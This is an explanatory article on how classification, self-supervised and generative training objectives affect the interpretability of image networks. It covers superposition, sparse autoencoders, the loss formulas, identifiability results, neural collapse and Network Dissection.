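# How the training objective affects interpretability in classifiers, self-supervised models and generative models

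## What are the three kinds of training, and what is concept alignment?

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a trained neural network respond to, and whether people can make sense of them. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, start out random. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve a single quantity, the training objective, such as the error in naming what a photograph shows. The objective usually concerns only the network's final output and doesn't specify what the numbers computed along the way should represent. Any order people find in those numbers is therefore a by-product of training, and a different objective might well have produced a different order.

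Most of the networks that researchers have compared were trained in one of three ways: with labels, by self-supervision, or to generate new data. Image networks that learn from captions don't fit neatly into any one of these groups and are called language-supervised models.

### The model families

A classifier predicts which category an example belongs to, from a list fixed in advance. It learns from examples that people have already labeled, so it is also called a supervised model. The usual example is a network trained on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels, such as "mud turtle" or "traffic light". If the network gives "mud turtle" too low a probability for a picture of one, training adjusts the weights to raise it. The picture may also show a log and a pond, but its only label is "mud turtle". Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties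 in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, object that such labels often reduce a rich image to one concept from a predefined list.

A self-supervised model learns without human labels. Its designers make up a task whose answers are already in the data, and they care about the task only for the representations the network builds while solving it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) calls these pretext tasks and divides image methods into two broad groups, one that fills in missing parts of a picture and one that compares pictures.

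Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing examples. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used version. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting the colours and blurring the result. A batch of 4,096 photographs gives 8,192 copies. For each copy, the network is trained to produce numbers that are more like those for the other copy of the same photograph than those for any of the remaining 8,190.

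Self-distillation does not use the other photographs. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two networks with the same design process different crops of one image. The "student" receives small and large crops, the "teacher" receives only large ones, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so it is not trained separately. Both networks could satisfy this objective by giving the same output for every image, so DINO applies two corrections to the teacher's output that together prevent this.

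In masked prediction, the network receives an image with some patches missing and has to fill them in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels, while some later methods predict a learned representation of the missing part. Models often mix tasks. For example, DINOv3, an image model from Meta, combines self-distillation over whole images with masked prediction over patches.

CLIP, from OpenAI, is the standard language-supervised model. It trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists of numbers. Google's SigLIP uses the same idea with a different formula for the error. The training works much like SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second crop. But people wrote the captions, so the training includes the words people use for things. Siméoni and colleagues therefore class CLIP as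 weakly supervised, and grouping it with DINO would be misleading.

Generative models produce new data that resemble their training data. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those pictures from real ones. StyleGAN, known for realistic pictures of people who do not exist, is a GAN. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy pictures. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeating this step many times. Google's Imagen uses diffusion to generate pictures from written prompts. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it, as GPT-4 does with text.

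These families overlap. A language model that predicts the next word is self-supervised, because the next word is already in the text, and it is also generative, because repeated prediction writes new text. Caron and colleagues count the language modelling behind GPT as self-supervised training. Chen and colleagues treat generative methods as one of two main branches of learning without labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early comparison of the insides of differently trained image networks, classifies a video-generating network as self-supervised. In practice, the choice between the two terms depends mostly on what the model is for. MAE generates pixels, but its users keep the representations and discard the pixels, whereas people use Imagen for the pictures it makes. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, so a conclusion that depended on which side of it MAE falls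 would be weak.

### Layers, units and features

A network computes in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its representation of the input. Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and compute one such list per patch. Each position in the list is a unit, which is either a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel with a value at every location in the image.

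A layer with 768 units represents each input, or each patch, as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of units, such as 0.6 times unit 5 plus 0.8 times unit 9. A single unit is the special case where all the weight is on that unit. Directions matter because a property the network represents may correspond to a mixture of units rather than a single unit.

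The literature has no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. They point out that the second would exclude something real in chemistry that a protein-structure network may have found but nobody understands yet. In work on comparing models, "feature" usually means a direction in a layer's activation space, most often one that a sparse autoencoder has found.

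In many layers, the network applies an operation to each unit separately, such as replacing negative values with zero (ReLU). This makes the units' own axes different from other directions, so features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Some layers don't have one, including the main stream of numbers that runs through a transformer. One could mix all the units in that stream together, undo the mixing in the next step, and the network would behave exactly the same. Looking for meaningful single units therefore makes sense only in layers with a privileged basis, and even there the units may not be meaningful.

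Units are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, and adds that this need not be a failure of training. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

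*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and any combination of colours is stored as the sum of their arrows. The reading for each colour is the projection of that sum onto the colour's arrow. If only red is present, red reads 1 and green and blue each read −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. If red and blue are both present, each reads ½ and green reads −1, so the readings are weaker but still correct. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as for no colour at all. This kind of storage therefore works only when few features are active at once. With five arrows, arranged as a pentagon, neighbours overlap positively, so a ReLU at zero no longer removes all of the interference.

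Elhage and colleagues cite the mathematical fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains that under the superposition hypothesis, a polysemantic network is a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron would represent a single concept. Superposition remains a hypothesis about networks in real use. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks with artificial data, and said it was unclear how much would generalise.

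A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version known as TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models and which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to a classifier, DINOv2 and SigLIP, it takes two lines:

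z = TopK(W(a − b))

reconstruction = zD

The letter a stands for the activations, the list of d numbers that the layer computes for one input. The offset b is a learned list of the same length. W is a learned table of weights that turns the d numbers into m scores, one for each entry in the dictionary, where m is larger than d. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves z, the code. D is the dictionary: m rows of d numbers, each row a direction in the layer's space and so a feature. Multiplying z by D adds up the K chosen rows in proportion to their scores. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring the reconstruction as close as possible to a. (Gao and colleagues also add b back at the end, which the two-line form leaves out.)

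*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people understand the features of vision models, uses dictionaries of 7,680 features for most of its networks and lets 38 of them be active per patch. Neither of the two lines contains a term for concepts. The hope is that the most efficient way to rebuild activations from a few pieces is to use the pieces the network itself uses. This is plausible, but a good reconstruction does not prove it. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each one as its own entry, and nobody would learn anything from it.

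### Decodability, concept alignment and human interpretability

People who say that a network "represents grass" may mean that one can recover the presence of grass from its representation, that some unit or feature stands for grass, or that a person inspecting the feature can tell what it stands for. These claims need different evidence.

Decodability is the weakest of them. The usual test is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced as a general tool. The experimenter freezes the network, records a layer's representations of many labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. The probe never alters the network, and Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. The test is informative because the classifier must be linear. The raw pixels already contain all the information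 about whether a lion is in the picture, as does a hexadecimal printout of the image file, but a person could not quickly find the lion from the printout. A successful linear probe shows that the information is in an easily usable form. The probe's weights also give a direction, but that direction depends on which property the experimenter chose to label.

Concept alignment is the degree to which a unit or feature responds to one concept that people recognise, such as "wheel" or "grass". To measure it, researchers check whether any existing unit or feature matches the concept, rather than fitting a new direction to it. Bau and colleagues score the match by the overlap between the image regions where a unit fires and the regions that people have labelled with the concept's name. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use the phrase much more broadly, to mean that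 AI systems and humans understand the world through the same concepts. They warn that similar representations do not guarantee this. A network could have many units that respond to grass and still lack this shared understanding.

Human interpretability depends on people as well as networks, so measuring it requires an experiment with people. Colin and colleagues divide it into two abilities: predicting where in a new image a feature will fire, and describing what the feature represents. For a given feature, people may be able to do either one without the other. Concept alignment is not a safe substitute for testing people, because a feature that everyone understands will score badly if its name is missing from the list of concepts used.

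An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a layer has four units, and four properties of an image affect them: whether it contains grass, a wheel, and each of two faint patterns of pixel noise, A and B, which nobody notices by eye. Each property that is present adds 1 to a unit or subtracts 1 from it, as follows.

| | Grass | Wheel | Noise A | Noise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
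| Unit 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The average of the four units is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there is none, because the wheel and the noise cancel. A linear probe for grass would therefore be right every time.

Yet no unit stands for grass. Unit 2, for example, takes the value 1 for both a plain lawn and a bare wall with noise A. People would also struggle to predict the values of these units. The pictures that activate unit 1 most strongly all show wheels on grass, so a sensible observer would predict a high value for a lawn and a low one for a wall. But unit 1 takes the value 1 for a lawn without noise and 2 for a wall with both kinds of noise.

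This layer has as many units as properties, so there is no superposition. The units are polysemantic only because the properties lie along mixtures of them. This mixing doesn't harm the network's performance, since the next layer can reverse it, as Bau and colleagues point out for rotations in general. A sparse autoencoder might or might not recover a grass feature here. With K = 1 and a dictionary of sixteen, it could reconstruct the layer perfectly by keeping one feature for each combination of the four properties. Eight of those features would involve grass, but none would fire for grass in general, and a person could not tell apart those that differ only in the noise.

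### Why the comparison matters

Much of what researchers believe about the insides of image networks comes from studying ImageNet classifiers. Alain and Bengio demonstrated their probes on two of them, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The curve detectors that Elhage and colleagues cite as a clear case of neurons matching features come from InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, were applied to language models before vision models. Researchers now apply all these methods, and often the expectations that go with them, to networks trained with quite different objectives.

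Colin and colleagues observe that CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 serve as general-purpose components in a wide range of systems, with clinical decision support and autonomous driving among the proposed uses. They also note that surprisingly little work compares how understandable these networks' features are. A doctor given an explanation in terms of a network's features relies on those features meaning what their names suggest. If they do in classifiers but not in DINOv3, an explanation based on DINOv3's features will look just as convincing but be wrong.

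The same measurement can also mean different things for different models. A probe for ImageNet categories tests an ImageNet classifier on distinctions it was trained to make, but it tests a self-supervised network on distinctions that network learned without labels, if it learned them at all. Equal scores on that probe would not show that the two networks organise their representations in the same way.

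## What does each objective reward a network for representing?

A loss is the formula that gives a training objective its numerical value, and training adjusts the network to reduce that value. The loss scores only the network's output, but the network can't produce a good output without representing certain information about its input. Each loss therefore sets a minimum for what the network has to represent.

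These minimums are easy to compare on an invented set of 512 images, one for each combination of 8 shapes, 4 backgrounds, 4 colours and 4 positions. Identifying one image takes 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The shape accounts for 3 bits and each of the other properties for 2.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the representation of image x, and u · v is the dot product of two vectors (lists of numbers), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of fixed magnitude, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. Each formula gives the loss for one example, and training averages it over many examples.

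### The losses, applied to 512 images

Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy:

loss = −log [ exp(w_c · f(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(x)) ]

Here c is the correct category, w_k is a learned list of weights for category k, and the sum runs over all categories. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. The image affects the loss only through these probabilities, so two images that should get the same probabilities can share a representation without raising the loss. A shape classifier therefore needs to represent 3 bits. It may represent all 64 images of a star identically and discard their colour, position and background. In a photograph, the background can be evidence for the category, as a pond is for "mud turtle", so representing water can lower an ImageNet classifier's loss even on pictures whose labels don't refer to water.

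Contrastive learning commonly uses the InfoNCE loss, here in the form that Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, analyse:

loss = −log [ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x) · f(x_i⁻)/τ) ) ]

The second altered copy of the image is x⁺, the other images are x_i⁻, and the temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is again cross-entropy, here for the task of finding the other copy among all the candidates. A SimCLR batch has 8,191 candidates, so a network that represents every image identically has a loss of log 8,191, or about 9.0.

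Suppose the alterations replace the colour and position at random. Neither property then helps to find the other copy, and representing them would only make the two copies' representations less alike. Shape rules out seven candidates in eight, which lowers the loss by about log 8, or 2.1 nats, assuming many candidates and a low temperature. Under the same assumptions, shape and background together leave one candidate in 32 and lower the loss by about log 32, or 3.5 nats. The ideal solution therefore uses 5 bits to represent shape and background, though a real network might learn the shape and make little progress on the background.

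The choice of alterations determines which differences matter, much as labels do for a classifier. If the designers did not alter colour, the network could use 7 bits. Captions have a similar role in a language-supervised model such as CLIP. If every caption named the shape and the colour, the network could again use 5 bits, but it would keep colour and drop the background.

DINO's self-distillation turns the outputs of the student and the teacher into lists of probabilities over the same K entries, to which nobody has assigned a meaning:

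loss = −Σ_k t_k log s_k

The teacher's probabilities t come from one crop and the student's probabilities s from another. The loss again rewards discarding whatever the crops and colour distortions change. But no other images appear in this formula, so it doesn't directly penalise giving two different images the same output. Only DINO's corrections to the teacher discourage this. Centring keeps one entry from dominating for all images, and sharpening keeps each output from spreading evenly over the entries. Both corrections would allow sorting the collection into 8 groups by shape or 32 groups by shape and background, so the minimum is less definite than for a contrastive loss.

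Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the representation of something missing from the input, such as the next frame of a video. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write their loss as

loss = ‖g(f(x_now)) − f(x_next)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between a small network g's prediction of the next frame's representation and the actual representation. R is a penalty that prevents all representations from becoming the same, and λ sets its weight. Levy and colleagues prove that, among the sets of properties that fit into the representation, an ideally trained network of this kind keeps the set whose present values together carry the most information about that set's own next values. This differs from simply dropping whatever is unpredictable.

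Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist who rides at the next step only if the light is green now. The light's colour doesn't predict its next colour, and the cyclist's movement doesn't predict the next movement, so either property alone is worth 0 bits. Together they are worth 1 bit, because the light predicts the cyclist. A fixed background with four possible values would be worth 2 bits, so it would displace the pair if there was room for only one. In small artificial image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that a random feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting others.

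Masked reconstruction compares pixels:

loss = average over hidden patches of ‖patch − d(f(visible patches))‖²

The decoder d reconstructs the hidden patches from the representation of the visible ones. If half of a red star is visible, the decoder needs the star's shape, colour and position, as well as the background, to draw the other half. The network may therefore need to represent all 9 bits, if the visible patches reveal them. It can still discard details that don't help reconstruct the hidden patches, such as random grain in a visible patch. When the hidden content is uncertain, squared error favours the average of the possibilities, which is usually blurred.

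A diffusion model learns from images with added noise:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

loss = ‖ε − n(noisy image, a)‖²

Here ε is the noise, n is the network that estimates it, and a ranges from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image, because either can be calculated from the other using the first line. The best estimate of the clean image is an average over many possible images when the noise is heavy, but the network has to get the details right when the noise is light.

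The finished generator should produce each of the 512 images equally often, so it has to account for all 9 bits. A generator that always put the shape in the same corner would produce only 128 of the images. A GAN's objective requires the same in theory, although in practice GANs often miss part of their training data. Neither objective requires any single layer to hold all 9 bits. Many diffusion networks have connections that carry fine detail past the middle layers, so those layers could hold much less.

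| Property | Bits | Shape classifier | Contrastive learner | Masked reconstruction | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | needed | useful | useful | needed |
| Background | 2 | optional | useful | useful | needed |
| Colour | 2 | optional | harmful | useful | needed |
| Position | 2 | optional | harmful | useful | needed |
| Total rewarded | 9 | 3 | up to 5 | up to 9 | 9 |

### Do networks discard what they don't need?

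The table lists what each objective would reward an ideal network for representing. Whether trained networks represent anything more has to be tested, and most of the evidence is about classifiers and self-supervised models.

Some classifiers come close to the minimum. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studies classifiers that kept training after they had fitted their training images. In the last layer, the images of each category drew together until they were nearly one point. The category averages moved as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair, and the network in effect chose the category with the nearest average. With C categories, the cosine of that angle approaches −1/(C − 1). For the eight shapes, the cosine would be −1/7, and the 64 images of each shape would share one point, so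 the layer would no longer distinguish their colour, position or background. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves for a three-layer network that a small loss with a small gradient implies that the images of each category have nearly collapsed to one point.

Collapse is much weaker on hard tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that, in the original results, the ratio of variation within categories to variation between them is around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that collapse is also weaker in intermediate layers. Interpretability researchers often study these layers.

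Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the invented collection. They trained networks on artificial images to predict only the object's category, then used a linear model to predict other properties from the representation. For object size in one dataset, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when predicting from raw pixels. For horizontal position in another dataset, it was 0.90, compared with 0.28. So these classifiers kept properties that were not obviously needed to predict the labels. Raw pixels are a weak comparison, though, because an untrained network might also make size or position easier to read. The experiments on ImageNet photographs did include untrained networks, and some properties, such as brightness, were readable from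 those too.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a theorem that would explain such results. It is an identifiability theorem: it gives conditions under which training must recover the hidden factors that generated the data, up to some simple transformation. They assume that an image comes from a point z on a sphere, that the image determines z, and that the points of each category c scatter around a centre v_c, with a concentration κ. If all categories are equally common, the logarithm of the odds of category c against category k is

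κ(v_c − v_k) · z

A perfect classifier has to reproduce these odds for every image. If there are enough categories and their centres are sufficiently spread out, the odds determine z completely, and the representation must be a linear function of z. The classifier then keeps variation within a category because an odd-looking star is slightly more likely to belong to another category.

This seems to contradict neural collapse, in which variation within a category disappears, but overlap between categories probably explains the difference. If no star could ever be a square, the correct odds are infinite for every star, and nothing forces the network to distinguish one star from another. The simulations fit this reading. When Reizinger and colleagues packed each category tightly around its centre, the share of the variance in z that they could recover linearly fell from over 99% to 65.5%. Real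 labels give one category with certainty, but real photographs are often ambiguous, so it isn't clear which case better describes an ImageNet classifier.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove a similar theorem for contrastive learning. They assume that the hidden factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the second copy's factors scatter around the first's equally in every direction. They also assume that the image determines the factors and that the number of comparison images is unlimited. A network that minimises InfoNCE then recovers all the factors up to a rotation and a change of scale. In the invented collection, the learner recovered only 5 bits of 9 because the alterations randomised colour completely and left shape untouched, which breaks the assumption of equal scatter. Practical augmentations are probably somewhere between equal scatter and this extreme. *InfoNCE: Identifying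 the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) allows the augmentations to change some factors more than others, but its theorem is for a modified loss.

The first such result for JEPAs comes from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). LeJEPA brings the representations of two related views together while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction. Suppose the hidden factors are also independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. A component of the representation that is linear in the factors then has a correlation of 0.9 too, while a purely quadratic component has 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one has 0.9³, or about 0.73. The loss rewards correlation, so the best solution is linear, and it equals the true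 factors up to a rotation.

Klindt and colleagues prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian factors. When they trained on pictures of a two-jointed robot arm in randomly sampled Gaussian positions, the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. With positions from the arm's actual movements, the angles never explained more than about half, though those movements broke several of the theory's assumptions at once. On ImageNet photographs, linear probes for nine annotated properties averaged 67.7% accuracy for LeJEPA and 58.9% for DINO, compared with 55.5% for raw pixels and 50% for guessing. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to curved spaces of factors and finds that a target distribution with the wrong geometry distorts the representation.

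These theorems describe exact minimums in idealised settings, so they can't establish what any particular network contains. They do make it less surprising that linear probes work on models with such different objectives. They don't cover diffusion models.

### Contrastive and masked transformers compared

A more direct check is to train the same kind of network with two losses and compare the internal representations. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares two vision transformers of the same size, both trained on ImageNet without labels. One was trained with MoCo v3, which uses a contrastive loss, and the other with SimMIM, which reconstructs masked patches.

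Attention is the operation through which each patch of an image collects information from other patches. In the later layers of MoCo, a contrastive model, patches drew on distant parts of the image, and on almost the same ones wherever they were, typically the outline of the main object. As a result, the representations of different patches became alike. In SimMIM, a masked model, attention stayed local and varied from patch to patch. Other contrastive and masked models differed in the same way, with DINO behaving like the contrastive ones.

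We would expect patch representations to be more alike under a contrastive loss than under a loss for filling in missing patches. A contrastive loss scores one summary of the whole image, so it doesn't require the patch representations to differ. To fill in a missing patch, a network must represent what is next to it.

When Park and colleagues tested the two models on images with altered textures, MoCo also relied more on shape than SimMIM did, and more than even a supervised transformer. Fine-grained noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's. We would roughly expect this from the losses too, since the cropping, blurring and colour distortion used to train MoCo damage texture more than overall shape, while SimMIM needs texture to reconstruct pixels.

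On linear probes for ImageNet categories, SimMIM scored higher in the early layers and MoCo in the later ones, but SimMIM's best layer was worse than MoCo's best. Judging only by the minimum each objective requires, the masked model should hold at least as much information. Masked models overtake contrastive ones when researchers train all the weights on labels, at least in larger networks, so SimMIM may hold the category in a form that a linear probe can't use.

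MoCo and SimMIM differ not only in their losses but also in other ways, such as how they alter the training images. Park and colleagues therefore also trained hybrids on a weighted sum of the two losses. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, the early layers behaved like those of a masked model and the later layers like those of a contrastive one. Some hybrids also outperformed both the purely contrastive and purely masked models, on linear probes and after further training. These results make it more likely that the losses themselves cause the differences, though they come from a few networks on one dataset.

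### Why the loss does not choose the units

None of this determines which units hold the information. For example, a representation might have two units, with values (1, 0) for an image of a star and (0, 1) for an image of grass. The dot product of these vectors is 0. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 0, but both units now respond to both the star and the grass.

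The same is true in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so

(R f(x)) · (R f(y)) = f(x) · RᵀR f(y) = f(x) · f(y)

InfoNCE depends on the representations only through dot products between embeddings, so applying the same rotation to every image's final embedding leaves the loss unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* for all unconstrained contrastive losses that use only pairwise similarities. It holds even when labels decide which images belong together, as *CCAR* (2026) points out.

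With cross-entropy, the network learns both f(x) and the weights w_k. Rotating them together leaves w_k · f(x) unchanged, so equally good solutions exist in every orientation. A masked model's decoder can also compensate for a rotation if it starts with a linear layer. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if a JEPA has zero prediction error and no penalty on the shape of the distribution, its representation could even be stretched or skewed without raising the error. LeJEPA's Gaussian target removes that freedom but still permits every rotation. Neural collapse doesn't settle the orientation either, since equal angles between categories remain equal after a rotation.

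The loss alone therefore does not favour concept-aligned units at such a layer, whether the network is trained with labels or with any of these other objectives. Something else in training evidently favours them, because when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of a trained classifier, fewer of its units matched concepts.

One candidate is the nonlinearity, since a ReLU after the layer gives it a privileged basis. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the output of SimCLR. Dot products of non-negative lists can't be negative, so the loss now pushes the dot products of unrelated images towards zero, which is only possible if the images share almost no active units. Around 90% of the units were zero for any given image, compared with almost none in ordinary SimCLR. The images that activated a given unit also came from the same class more often. In the star and grass example, the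 only rotations or reflections that keep every value non-negative either leave the units unchanged or swap them.

This experiment suggests that a small change in architecture can make units more meaningful under the same kind of objective, at least partly because of sparsity. The change is only a partial solution. In some of the networks, 86 of 512 units never became active for any image, and *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that features common to many images still interfere with the alignment. Still, the result means that a difference in units between a classifier and a contrastive network could come from the nonlinearity at the layer under study.

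The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights, can also make the units' axes special, giving the network what is called a privileged basis. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes a test that rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same network as it would without the rotation. Adam, a common optimiser, does not, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a language model's residual stream unexpectedly has a privileged basis, and tentatively attributed this to Adam.

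It is less clear that Adam favours meaningful axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of their parameters. In a small matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the hidden coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while the solution from gradient descent stayed the same to within rounding error. But over twelve such problems, the original coordinates gave no better results on average than the rotated ones.

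## Do classifiers have more units that match named concepts than self-supervised networks?

The training losses do little to determine whether concepts line up with individual units in a layer, so researchers have to measure this. The best-known method is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. By this measure, classifiers had many more units that matched objects than the self-supervised networks of the time. Those networks are long out of date, and the few comparisons with newer ones do not show such a clear gap.

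### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The method starts with Broden, a collection of images that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing datasets. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts, which are objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

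The experimenter runs every image through the network and records each unit's activation at every location. Each unit gets its own threshold, set so that the activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all locations in the collection. After enlarging the activation map to the size of the labelled image, the experimenter marks the pixels above the threshold as the region where the unit fires. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union of their two regions:

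IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Both counts cover the whole collection except images that have no labels of the concept's type. A unit is a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, it counts only for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so five units that detect "dog" add only one to the score.

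Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 pixels, grass covers 40,000, and the two regions share 4,000. Together they cover 46,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/46,000, or 0.087. The unit passes the 0.04 threshold, although 60% of the pixels it fires on are not grass and it misses 90% of the grass. It would still pass with only 1,924 shared pixels, about 19% of those it fires on.

This is a loose test, but scores are low partly because the unit fires on so little of the collection. Even if all 10,000 pixels lay on grass, the IoU would be only 0.25. If 10,000 pixels are 0.5% of the collection, grass covers 2% of it, so a unit that fired at random would share about 200 pixels with the grass and have an IoU of 0.004. Passing is therefore decent evidence that the unit is related to grass, but not that it represents grass alone.

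The fixed share of firing also makes some concepts harder to match than others. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. To match such a colour, a unit must have about 74% of its firing on it, compared with 19% for the grass. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) show that when units may fire on more of the image, more of them match colours, textures and other general concepts. Two units that had matched paintings and horses, for example, both matched "brown".

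Zhou and colleagues also asked human raters to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places, the raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable, including 114 object units, 23 texture units and 12 colour units. They accepted 71% of the method's labels for these units, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. They accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units.

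### The rotation test

In three classifiers, the units of a layer matched more distinct concepts than random directions in the same layer did. Bau and colleagues first tested whether units match concepts simply because most directions do. They trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to classify places. They then randomly rotated the space of its last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones, and dissected the layer again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on an ImageNet classifier and another place classifier, and the number dropped sharply in both.

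Rotating a representation removes no information, as a further experiment confirms. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a place classifier, then reinitialised and retrained the upper ones. The network reached 51.9% accuracy with the original representation and 51.7% with a rotated one.

So the units of these classifiers are unusual directions. But the experiment also shows that a layer can lose four-fifths of its unique detectors while the rest of the network can still work just as well. A low count in a self-supervised network would therefore not show that the network fails to represent the concepts, because it might represent them along mixtures of units. All the published rotation experiments used classifiers, so they don't establish whether a self-supervised network's units are equally unusual.

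Training choices other than the objective can also change the number of detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, to the place classifier, it had far fewer detectors and slightly higher accuracy. They suspect that the rescaling lets training rotate the layer more easily. That explanation is incomplete, because the ResNets they tested also use batch normalisation and had more unique detectors than any other architecture. But ResNets also have many more units in the last layer, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. The older VGG architecture had the most as a share of all units.

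### Classifiers and early self-supervised networks

The 2017 study compared classifiers with ten self-supervised networks, and the extended version used twelve. All but one were AlexNets or close variants, and their training tasks were older than any of the methods described so far. One network restored the colours of a grey image, one reassembled shuffled pieces of a picture, and one predicted the sound of a video from a single frame. Others tracked moving objects, sorted video frames or filled in a missing region.

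A place classifier had the largest number of unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues write on their project page that none came close to the classifiers. The detectors also varied with the task. The colour-restoring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, though it had some for heads. The sound and puzzle networks had some object and part detectors. The colour and tracking networks had mostly texture detectors, and Bau and colleagues note that these tasks may require only textures. They hypothesise that units come to represent whatever concepts a network needs for its task.

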